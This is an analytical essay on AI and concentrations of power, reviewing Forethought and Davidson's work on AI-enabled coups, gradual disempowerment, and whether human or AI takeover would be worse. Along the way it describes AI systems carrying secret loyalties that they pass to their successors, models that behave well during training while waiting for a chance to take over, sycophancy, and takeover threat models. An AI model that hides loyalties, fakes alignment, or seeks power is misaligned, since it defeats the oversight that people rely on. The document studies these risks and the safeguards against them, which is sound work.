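Who gains depends on who can direct the tool. If only the committee's chair can, the majority party may investigate contracts signed under the previous government and ignore those it signed itself. Opposition members gain if they can run their own searches, and voters gain if the committee publishes what it finds. Where one party controls both the legislature and the ministry, the tool may mostly help the party's leaders control their ministers.

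If the ministry got a copy of the tool, it could also test each draft contract and reword it until the tool no longer flagged it. If this worked for nine-tenths of the 360 improper contracts that the tool would have caught, the staff would find only 36 improper contracts among 828 flags, and might reasonably stop trusting the tool. Meanwhile, the minister could announce that an independent AI had found almost nothing wrong.

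Or the ministry might plausibly insist that sensitive records stay on its own secure computers. Its technicians would then run the software and could see what the committee was searching for. They could also use it on their colleagues, because software that can find a hidden payment among a million messages can also find the official who told the committee about it.

The legislature could make this harder by keeping the software under its own control and getting payment records directly from the treasury. It could also have the staff check a random sample of the contracts that the tool hadn't flagged. After the ministry learned to cheat, about 364 of some 39,000 unflagged contracts would be improper, so a sample of 300 would contain about three. Before that, such a sample would usually have contained none. But this check would use a quarter of the staff's time, and it only works if they can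 still judge a contract without the tool.

They might lose that ability even if nobody cheated. If the ministry used AI to write longer and more complicated contracts, the committee would need AI to keep up. After years of confirming flags, experienced staff might stop reading whole contracts, and new recruits might never learn to. In practice, an improper contract would then be whatever the tool flagged, and the people who trained it would decide much of what the legislature noticed. *Who's in Charge?* predicts the same drift when teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone. This could happen well before AI replaced any officials.

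Buterin expects a more extreme version of this with superintelligence. He thinks a society whose machines take orders from ordinary humans would be unstable, because rivals that let their machines decide would outperform it. His 2025 essay proposes using AI as a tool for now, then linking it more and more closely to the brain until superintelligence is a combination of machines and people. That might keep humans involved in decisions, but it would also bring back the danger of someone controlling people through their implants.

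### Doubts about giving everyone AI

*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, a forum post whose author says it took about an hour and a half to write, is sceptical of spreading AI through the economy as a remedy. It argues that businesses already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, so a little extra effort would change little. Spreading AI would also speed up its development, and so might not keep people useful for longer. The author doubts that open-weight models can stay competitive with the big companies' systems, and thinks that forcing the companies to publish their most capable models would be very dangerous.

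The author prefers "mandatory interoperability", a legal requirement that AI companies let outsiders retrain their models extensively, either through the companies' own systems or through secure third parties that hold copies of the models. Many firms could then compete to offer versions loyal to the customer, without anyone publishing the model's parameters. Telecoms regulators have imposed something similar by separating networks from the services that run on them.

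This would support the author's proposal for a personal AI representative for everyone. It could invest its owner's savings as skilfully as a rich person's representative would, or warn its owner that voters were about to lose control of a government. The author also wants companies to release new models more often, so that the public's AI doesn't fall far behind what the companies use internally.

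One commenter thinks AI representatives would arrive too early or too late. As long as AI needs a skilled user, the legal departments of corporations and governments will get more out of it than an overworked person with no expertise. Once skill no longer matters, AI will already have made most people's work worthless. The commenter also asks what a representative could do for a labourer with nothing left to bargain with, and expects governments to interfere. For example, a government might require every representative to obey the law over its owner, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter imagines a citizen with one older model facing a government that runs tens of thousands of newer ones.

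A third commenter replies that powerful parties and companies have different interests, so some would try to corrupt the system but others would defend it. Laine, another participant, argues that people who benefit from AI early will have more power when the fastest changes come.

The timing objection is serious if people have to outmanoeuvre a corporation by themselves, but it is weaker in a democracy that still works, because voters far outnumber corporate lawyers. An AI representative could explain what a bill would do to its owner's pension without having to outwit a ministry, but it would have to be honest and reach people while their votes still decided something.

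### What has to be true about attack and defence

Buterin's recommendation differs somewhat from Drago and Laine's. He wants tools that are better at protecting than at destroying, such as air filters, which are hard to use as weapons. General-purpose AI lacks this bias towards protection, because a model that finds a weakness in a program can help the owner repair it or a thief exploit it. Buterin criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who neglect defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he says, the world remains at risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then rules permanently. So d/acc supports clean air and secure software much more strongly than it supports powerful AI for everyone.

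Drago and Laine want everyone to have powerful AI, so they need the hardening against disasters to work. Otherwise, wide access would let more people cause a disaster, which is the worry Persson and Savulescu have about raising intelligence.

How reliable defences need to be depends on the threat. In Buterin's pandemic example, they can fail to prevent many infections and still work, because the outbreak shrinks as long as the average patient infects fewer than one other person. Defences must be far more reliable against an attack that needs to succeed only once. If they stopped 99% of attempts and attackers made 50 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one got through that year would be about 40%.

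AI may help the owner of a program and a criminal find the same flaw on the same day. The criminal can use it immediately, but a hospital that uses the program may take months to update its machines. Faster discovery then helps the attacker unless repairs become faster as well.

The view also assumes that people will get a chance to learn from failure. Buterin takes hope from how people dealt with smog and the damaged ozone layer after seeing the harm, but he accepts that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to repair the damage. His 2025 essay therefore matches defences to the ways an AI might take over: secure computers against hacking, protection from disease against an engineered plague, and better information against manipulation. The list is sensible, but an AI much cleverer than people might find a method that isn't on it. These defences also do nothing for workers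 whom nobody needs, since gradual disempowerment can happen without an attack.

Even people who favour wide access accept some restrictions. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes keeping a safeguard against bioweapons on every retrained model and every personal representative. Whoever ran this safeguard could also use it to block other things, so the paper recommends limiting the tighter restrictions to bioweapons and similar dangers, and at least requiring companies to be open about their rules and how they ban users.

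## How a few people could use obedient AI to take power

An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants could help that owner seize power, even though it wouldn't seize power for itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies using AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the risk, because developers can align a system to one person. If alignment isn't solved, plotters might still trust an AI that only seemed loyal, take power with its help and then lose that power to it.

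### Why coups need other people

In a military coup, officers take power abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on their own power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

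A small number of soldiers can carry out a military coup. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 did the same in Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson, drawing on the scholar Naunihal Singh, explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope nobody contradicts them. Or they call the commanders together and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest oppose it, as long as the opponents don't know how many they are.

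Plotters need a few people to act and many others to stand aside. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A general planning a coup there has to worry that someone he approaches will report him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he needs 200 accomplices and each has a 2% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that all of them keep quiet is less than 2%. If AI could do most of the work and he needed only ten people, the chance would be about 82%.

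Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that took power in a coup but became so widely unpopular that it handed power to a more democratic government. It needed the rest of society to keep the country working, and its own soldiers belonged to that society. With sufficiently advanced AI and robots, such a government could have replaced the people who stopped cooperating. It might not have had to replace all of them, because keeping the army, the power stations and the tax office running could be enough to outlast a strike. AI might also have helped it govern better, which would have reduced discontent without elections.

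### Loyal machines in place of people

The simplest way to remove the risk of refusal is to give AI the jobs of people who might refuse. This could happen before anyone plans a coup. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a government that fears a rival power hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

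Davidson thinks a robot army that obeys only the president could even be legal in the United States. The framers clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but they didn't have robots in mind, and Davidson isn't confident that the Constitution's text forbids such an army. He notes that President Trump has met some resistance from the military when he wanted its help against protests. A loyal robot army would send the protesters home, probably without shooting anyone. The president could then ignore the courts a little more each month. He would win a constitutional crisis even if only 10% of the robots were loyal to him, as long as the other 90% did nothing.

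Loyal AI in government offices could do a lot of damage even without robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every opponent and leave supporters alone. Human officials can leak such a plan or carry it out slowly. According to the Forethought report, replacing officials is especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

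### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to want one, since a head of state can often demand loyalty openly. If AI did most of the company's research, few people would be able to notice the secret loyalty. Each generation of AI could then pass it to the next, and eventually to systems that the company's AI designed for the army. By 2025 researchers had built models with hidden aims, though these were basic and easy to detect.

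Davidson sees bigger technical obstacles here than in an executive coup. A better test might reveal the secret loyalty years later. An automated army would also have hundreds of different systems, and keeping hidden control of them all may be very hard while the military looks for this kind of tampering. His interviewer added that an executive who knew AI could hide its loyalties should worry that it was hiding some from him. Davidson doubts this would stop a company that already trusted its AI enough to sell it widely, though he agrees that companies worried about misalignment would be more hesitant.

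The remaining mechanism in the Forethought report is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI automates AI research, those months could give a company an enormous lead, and the researchers who now share access to the best models might lose their jobs. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. An executive or official in sole control of these copies could use them to get superhuman political advice or take over robots the army had already deployed. Automated factories could also build weapons without workers who might alert the authorities.

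Exclusive access to the most capable AI makes the other two mechanisms easier, because the AI can advise a leader on how to get loyal systems into the army, or hide a loyalty that weaker systems can't find. But exclusive access is the easiest of the three to counter, since it ends if a competitor catches up. A president who openly controls the army's robots is in a stronger position, because he can keep that control even if every citizen has equally good AI.

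Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He supposes that a coup might take two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, then wonders whether to go higher because a company or a president could carry one out. The figure is mainly useful for seeing how he ranks the danger against AI takeover, to which he gives about the same probability. He has argued elsewhere that human takeover might be worse.

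### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, thinks wealth could also let a few people make all the important decisions without seizing any institution. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, brings in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output, while workers receive about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year. A company with the only AI able to do most of that work could become rich enough to influence governments or bypass them. It would also have fewer employees to persuade. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run, but a company of similar size run by AI might need very few.

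Control of information would make such a company harder to oppose. People may come to rely on AI advisers to understand fast changes, and those advisers may favour the companies that made them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. A company could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually, offering help in the next election. Hadshar says this is the least studied part of her argument, and that people may resist such persuasion quite well.

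Institutions might also respond too slowly. If AI transforms the economy within a year or two, elections every four years give voters little influence over the change. Drago and Laine argue that governments would also have less reason to listen to voters if they got most of their revenue from AI companies.

Hadshar illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI. In 2029 the government merges the country's AI projects under a council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats because it has the best technology. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI compute, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which mostly come from the same two companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives have no need to take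 control of the council openly, though they could.

This story is easier to believe than one about a drone army, since every step has an ordinary justification and the public has no obvious moment to resist. But it works only if the company keeps its lead for years, its bias escapes detection, and almost nobody outside the company has AI good enough to check its claims.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

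Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's and would stay that way. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, and growth might keep getting faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to cause a significant acceleration. In his simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so its output after time t is

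Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The larger economy now grows faster as well. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and all other countries form a trading bloc with 40%. When the leader's economy has grown fivefold, the bloc's has only slightly more than doubled, and the leader's share has risen to 78%. When the leader's economy has grown fiftyfold, its share is 96%.

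In the model, the leader also needs more than half of world output to start with. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise its share above half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

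Even a country with most of the world's output would find it expensive to stop trading, because no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines, for example. Davidson imagines every country's output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept this if growth had become so fast that the country's economy would soon recover.

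Davidson is more worried about copying, which is usually easier than inventing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German factory might then build new robots under instruction from American AI, and Germany would have them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, which would leave Americans poorer for a while. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

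A commenter in a discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the piece overestimates copying by other countries, because once AI has replaced the researchers, no humans are left to leak secrets and foreign spies have nowhere to work. The commenter argues that even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This may be right about secrets, but others could still buy the country's robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

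The effort required makes this outcome less likely in a democracy, where exporters, voters and friends of other countries would object. It becomes more likely after a coup, because a ruler with obedient AI throughout the government could ignore these objections. Davidson also thinks the United States and its allies might try together to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending their export controls on chips.

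A country that gained a lead in this way could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Otherwise, its lead might end once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up.

Davidson thinks it is conceivable but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world too. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected such capital to take about a year to double just after AI reached human level, which would be far too slow for the company to overtake the world. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the company's AI had first improved well beyond that level. The government would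 also have to let the company acquire the means to build an army.

### Making plotters need other people again

Many of the remedies in the Forethought report would again require a plotter to get several people to agree. The report recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could go through human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or need approval from several officials. More speculatively, governments could forbid autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own citizens.

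The army could also buy its AI from several independent suppliers. Davidson gives the example of a robot that runs on OpenAI's system but that Anthropic's system can shut down. If each company independently had a 10% chance of supplying a corrupted system, the chance that both systems were corrupted would be only 1%. But the chances wouldn't be independent if both companies had used the same AI to design their products, so the AI used for design would also have to come from separate projects.

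Auditors would check models for secret loyalties before deployment. They would need access to each model's internal workings and training data, and AI good enough to interpret what they found. Davidson suggests that companies also deposit a copy of every finished model with a trusted outside body. That body could retest the model years later with better methods, and a plotter inside the company couldn't destroy the evidence.

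Sharing access is harder, because the same capabilities could help terrorists. The Forethought report therefore recommends usually making strategic advice public, but giving hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research, and the public would have no access to it. This is a reasonable compromise between the dangers of coups and terrorism, but it works only while the institutions with access remain rivals. Ten rival institutions are much harder to recruit for a coup than one office, and much easier to watch than a million users.

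### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. Human agents already have this duty. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders remains legally responsible for it, which makes it harder for the boss to profit from crimes by delegating them. The boss could avoid this difficulty by using an AI agent without a similar duty.

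However, existing law may not cover everything an AI can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on what someone intended, and it is unclear how to apply that test to software.

A constitutional crisis would cause more trouble, because each side would claim that the law supports it. AI could be trained to follow the courts, but the Forethought report warns that this would let the judges stage a coup. If a supreme court today declared itself the legislature and the government as well, soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI trained to defer to it completely would obey. One possible answer is to have AI act on its prediction of what the judges would decide in good faith, although someone would have to define good faith.

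AI could also enforce the law too well. Davidson's interviewer pointed out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. Davidson agreed that even a careful requirement that AI follow the law might prevent too much change. He added that a country can't avoid the problem once it has automated its army, because the software will determine whether the army would stop a state from breaking away.

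Law-following AI seems most useful against military coups, because they are plainly illegal. It protects less against a leader who changes the law before giving the orders, as leaders in executive coups often do. The rules for government AI would therefore have to forbid some legal uses, such as benefiting a political party.

A powerful leader might try to remove all these safeguards. The Forethought report argues that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also predicts that many leaders would take power only if it happened to be easy. This last point is persuasive, because even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would deter the opportunists. The terms of service offer less security, since a government can pressure a company heavily or buy from a more willing one.

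### Would rivals and institutions stop it?

One objection is that the plotter's opponents would have powerful AI too. This is a good reply to the fear that only one group will have it, particularly if several companies stay close in capability. By April 2025, three companies had at some point led on a difficult science test that the Forethought report uses to compare them, and even three companies could expose one another. But equally powerful AI helps opponents much less against a leader who legally controls the machines. Davidson points out that opponents can't install their own software on the government's robots, and that an AI adviser has no legal authority to act in a ministry's name.

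Others expect present institutions to hold. Voters, journalists, courts and rich people all stand to lose from extreme concentration of power, and Hadshar accepts that they will fight hard to keep their power if they can tell what is happening. The absence of military coups in mature democracies supports this view, but those democracies had armies of people, so their record is weak evidence about armies of machines. The record on executive coups is less reassuring even without AI, given what happened in Venezuela and, in Davidson's view, Hungary. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence. Institutions probably have a good chance if the army and the civil service are automated slowly enough for legislatures to set conditions first, and a much worse one if this happens during a war scare.

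Warning people about these power grabs might do harm. Hadshar worries that the warnings could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to take power before somebody else does. Measures against one possible plotter can also help another. Stricter government oversight makes it harder for an AI company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A president could cite the risk of a coup by AI executives to justify putting his allies in charge of supervising them, and filling such posts with loyalists is already a common step in executive coups.

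Hadshar responds by recommending work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed descriptions of how to take power. But audits are only hard to misuse if the president doesn't choose all the auditors. The Forethought report proposes giving information about the companies' systems to government officials, independent experts and legislators from every major party, so that the president's allies would not be the only people outside the companies who could see it.

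## Whether rule by a few people would be worse than an AI takeover

A measure that prevents some AI takeovers may make human takeovers more likely, so its value depends partly on which would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that rule by a person would be worse. In the forum discussion, one reader said it was embarrassing how little thought the AI safety community had given the question. Another replied that people had considered it and concluded that a human ruler would probably be better.

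### Davidson's argument

Davidson expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors to survive and have children, and people still benefit from behaving selfishly. AI developers can choose what they reward, and they train models to give answers that seem kind, honest and helpful. They never reward selfishness on purpose. They can also monitor a model's behaviour constantly, and to some extent its reasoning, which no parent or police force can do with a person.

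But the relevant comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, and both are probably worse than the average AI system or person. This difference from the average matters more for AI, because Davidson is far less certain about what future AI systems will value than about what people value.

AI systems could be morally better than people on average and still produce worse rulers, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people's moral scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anyone scoring below −2 would seize power if they could. Those people would average about −2.4. Now suppose AI systems' scores also follow a bell curve, but with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Those below −2 would average about −3.6.

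Davidson then partly withdraws this picture. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom and property. Someone with excellent goals might take over to achieve them. So an AI takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. It would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

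Davidson expects people who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such people may enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might not care about human suffering, but it would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. He also gives a lot of weight to competence, because an AI able to take over the world should be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes. A human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

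He calls the piece a rough research note. One reader finished it thinking that the arguments favoured human takeover.

### The character of AI models

Davidson's optimism about AI values relies heavily on the models available in January 2025, which he describes as humble, cooperative and kind. Some experiments with early models support his view. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with about 37% for people. But in another game, in which players choose whether to help others, GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another over successive generations.

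A commenter in the forum discussion guessed that Anthropic's model Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Westerner, and that most other models were about as altruistic as the median Westerner or slightly less so. The commenter added that the models had nothing to gain or lose in these games, which makes generosity easier.

Others doubted that good behaviour is any evidence of good values. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well during training and wait for a chance to take over. Training would then reward a kind AI and a patient, hostile one equally. One reader asked a critic for evidence that Claude would become less nice if somebody fooled it into thinking it controlled the world. The critic conceded that Claude at the time probably wouldn't, but said that an AI able to rule the world would be a very different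 system.

Davidson himself worries about how companies will train future models, because he expects much of the training to consist of tasks such as programming, where software scores the result. This could encourage drives such as making constant progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might fill the future with activity that is almost worthless to people. He still expects some of the training in kindness to have an effect, and suggests adding more of it. For example, developers could train a programming model in a virtual company and sometimes assess how it treats its colleagues and customers.

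His description of honest, selfless models needs at least one qualification. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) calls current AI "highly sycophantic" and blames the way companies train it to be useful. A flattering model can seem kind while telling its user something false. Herd's remark is an observation, not a measurement, and it doesn't show that such a model would want power, but it is a reason not to treat pleasant conversations as evidence of good character. More useful tests would give a model a goal, a way to reach it by breaking the rules, and reason to think nobody was watching.

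### Why an AI takeover might still be worse

Human values vary, but most people like friendship, games, love and comfort. An AI takeover could produce a world with nothing anyone would value. Davidson doubts this, because he thinks people and AI systems naturally learn similar concepts. A commenter replied that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the pictures instead.

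This example is consistent with Davidson's claim about concepts, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. But it shows that the claim is not very reassuring, because people could understand an AI's goal perfectly well and still find the result worthless.

Whether rule by a few people would be worse than an AI takeover seems to depend mainly on how hard alignment turns out to be. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because difficulty would make AI takeovers both more likely and worse. If developers can reliably give AI good values, an AI that seizes power may have kept many of them, but if they can't, Davidson had no reason to expect AI to be better than people.

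A human ruler is also less likely to kill everyone. One commenter argued that, apart from physical needs, most human desires involve other people, such as the desire to be loved or feared. Another answered that past conquerors treated some people well because they needed those people's help. This commenter suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he wanted with AI. Even so, if a ruler left some people alive, their descendants might one day live better, which extinction would make impossible.

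Herd is much more hopeful about human rulers. He argues that the suffering they have caused came mostly from greed, rivalry and ignorance, and that obedient superintelligence would remove these causes. In one of his examples, a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with honest, highly capable AI advice would have seen through the promise. The AI would also make the ruler so rich and secure that generosity would require almost no sacrifice.

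He predicts a 90–99% chance of good or very good results if one powerful person controls superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. He thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer, because combining several people's wishes would reduce the influence of a horrible member.

Herd stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. No ruler has ever been as secure as the one he imagines. He discusses Russian serfdom at length to show that nobles were usually greedy rather than sadistic, but says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. A critic replies that being willing to hurt others for a small profit is a large part of what makes someone evil.

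Herd also debated the question with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). One commenter there argued that comfort often makes people complacent, and that a ruler who could ask the AI for help in becoming a better person might just as easily ask for better entertainment. If the ruler asked for moral advice, the result would depend partly on the outlook developers had given the AI. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and meets no difficulties unless he requests them.

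Herd is right that a secure ruler would have less reason to hurt people. But the ruler would also no longer need them, so how he treated them would depend largely on whether he already cared about them.

### Rulers who never die

A commenter on Davidson's argument saw some advantages in Stalin over "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, because human rulers have bodies, need sleep and want affection, and when they die, their heirs may be kinder. Someone replied that AI might make a ruler immortal and protect him from assassins.

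Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him very closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. AI might also help scientists stop biological ageing, which would keep the original ruler alive.

A ruler could use AI to preserve his regime after his death. He could write a constitution, align an AI system to enforce it, and give that system control of the police and army. Storing copies in many places would make the system hard to destroy. The AI systems in use might change as they learned, so the regime could reload the original to check that they still followed the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution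 means. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way if each could verify the other's AI.

Immortality would matter less if rulers eventually changed their minds, as Herd expects. He thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit himself to a fixed set of values, because that would mean giving up freedom. But future technology may let people edit their own beliefs and desires. Forethought suggests that a religious zealot might choose never to doubt again, and a political extremist might choose permanent loyalty to a party. Even a smaller change could last if people also made themselves want to keep it. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would probably never reverse the decision.

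The population might not want change either. A regime could design future people, or the AI systems that made up most of the population, to approve of it. It would then have little need for surveillance or secret police. Herd thinks rulers would find admiration less appealing if they had to force people to feel it, but many past rulers seem to have enjoyed admiration they had reason to distrust.

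Such a regime could be locked in even if change remained physically possible, because the rulers would never choose to change the system and nobody else would have the power to. An AI ruler could make its rule just as permanent, so lock-in doesn't by itself make human rule the worse outcome. Under lock-in, people could no longer count on every tyrant dying. But if the human ruler cared about others, lock-in could preserve that concern too.

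Forethought expects that an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, even if it killed everyone. AI takeover would therefore be worse in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than one under human control. That depends on which humans would be in control as well as on the AI.

### Weighing a measure

A measure against AI takeover is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it adds. Suppose it lowers the probability of AI takeover by a, while raising the probability of human takeover by h and of an attack that kills everyone by x. Each outcome also has a loss, written L. A loss of 1 means losing everything of value that the future would otherwise have contained. A future full of suffering could have a loss greater than 1, because it would be worse than having no future at all. The measure pays if:

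a × L(AI takeover) > h × L(human takeover) + x × L(extinction)

Suppose a programme makes a few thousand people much more intelligent. With their help, the chance of AI takeover falls from 20% to 14%. But some of them might seize power, so the chance of human takeover rises from 5% to 9%. One of them might also design a terrible weapon, which raises the chance of an extinction-level attack from 2% to 3%.

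If AI takeover and extinction each have a loss of 1, the programme prevents an expected loss of 0.06 and adds 0.01 through attacks, a net benefit of 0.05 before counting human takeover. It also raises the chance of human takeover by 0.04. The programme therefore does more good than harm unless human takeover has a loss of more than 1.25 (0.05 divided by 0.04).

That would be a demanding standard for rejecting the programme. Someone who thought human takeover exactly as bad as AI takeover would still approve of it. To reject it, they would have to think that a typical human takeover was worse than extinction, or that a small share of human takeovers were bad enough to raise the average. For example, if 95% of human takeovers had a loss of 0.3 and the other 5% led to rule by sadists, the average loss would exceed 1.25 only if rule by sadists were more than about 19 times as bad as extinction.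 People who fear enormous, permanent suffering might accept a figure like that.

The limit is much lower if the programme offers little protection. If it reduced the chance of AI takeover by only two percentage points, to 18%, its benefit after subtracting the risk of attacks would be 0.01, and dividing this by 0.04 gives a limit of 0.25. The programme would be worthwhile only if human takeover destroyed less than a quarter of the future's value, and believing that requires something like Herd's optimism about rulers. So a measure's effectiveness can matter more than whether people or AI would make worse rulers.

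The losses are also disputable. If an AI civilisation kept 30% of the future's value, AI takeover would have a loss of 0.7, and the limit in the original example would fall from 1.25 to 0.8. Someone who agreed with Davidson that human takeover was slightly worse, with a loss of 0.75, should still support the programme, because it lowers the chance of AI takeover by six percentage points and raises the chance of human takeover by only four.

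Human extinction might not mean a total loss either. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. That is a guess about the next few hundred million years, and a new civilisation wouldn't make extinction any better for people alive today. The possibility also makes little difference in this example, because the limit would rise only from 1.25 to 1.5 even if extinction caused no loss at all.

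A bigger problem is that the dangers affect one another. If the programme led rival governments to hurry their own AI projects, and this added two percentage points back to the chance of AI takeover, the limit would fall from 1.25 to 0.75. If a human ruler later lost power to AI that had only seemed loyal, counting both a human takeover and an AI takeover would count one disaster twice.

Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but obedient AI is also more useful to a person who wants to seize power. The AI takeovers that alignment work prevents may not be typical. A commenter on Davidson's argument pointed out that this work makes the difference when developers would otherwise have narrowly failed, and in those cases the AI might have kept some human values. If a measure prevented takeovers with a loss of only 0.5, the limit in the original example would fall to 0.5.

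The formula also leaves out gradual disempowerment and any concentration of power that stops short of takeover, such as a president gaining far too much power but still having to face elections. It compares the measure only with doing nothing, although a better option may be available. Herd is optimistic about secure rulers, but he would rather slow or pause AI development than have to choose between giving superintelligence to one person and giving it to everyone.

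## Whether stronger people defend better than they attack

The amplification programme in the worked example raised the chance of an attack that kills everyone from 2% to 3%. Both numbers were invented, and the real ones depend on what stops people from carrying out such attacks today. If some people want to but lack the ability, making people more capable could add to the danger. If almost nobody wants to, extra ability adds little danger, and most of it goes to people who would rather prevent attacks.

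### Ability or will?

Some evidence supports each view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons but lacked the means. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks they would probably have used them if they had succeeded. On the other hand, most drivers could kill many people on any day, as Persson and Savulescu point out, but hardly any do so on purpose.

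An attack needs both skill and malice. The earlier invented example treated the two as unrelated by giving everyone able to destroy the world the same one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. They are probably related, because learning to work with dangerous viruses takes years among colleagues who might notice that something is wrong. The risk today may therefore be lower than the example suggests. But a tool that lets people skip the training would add more danger than the example suggests, because they would also avoid the colleagues who might notice. In this respect, raising intelligence looks safer than handing out AI, since a cleverer person would still have to spend time in a laboratory.

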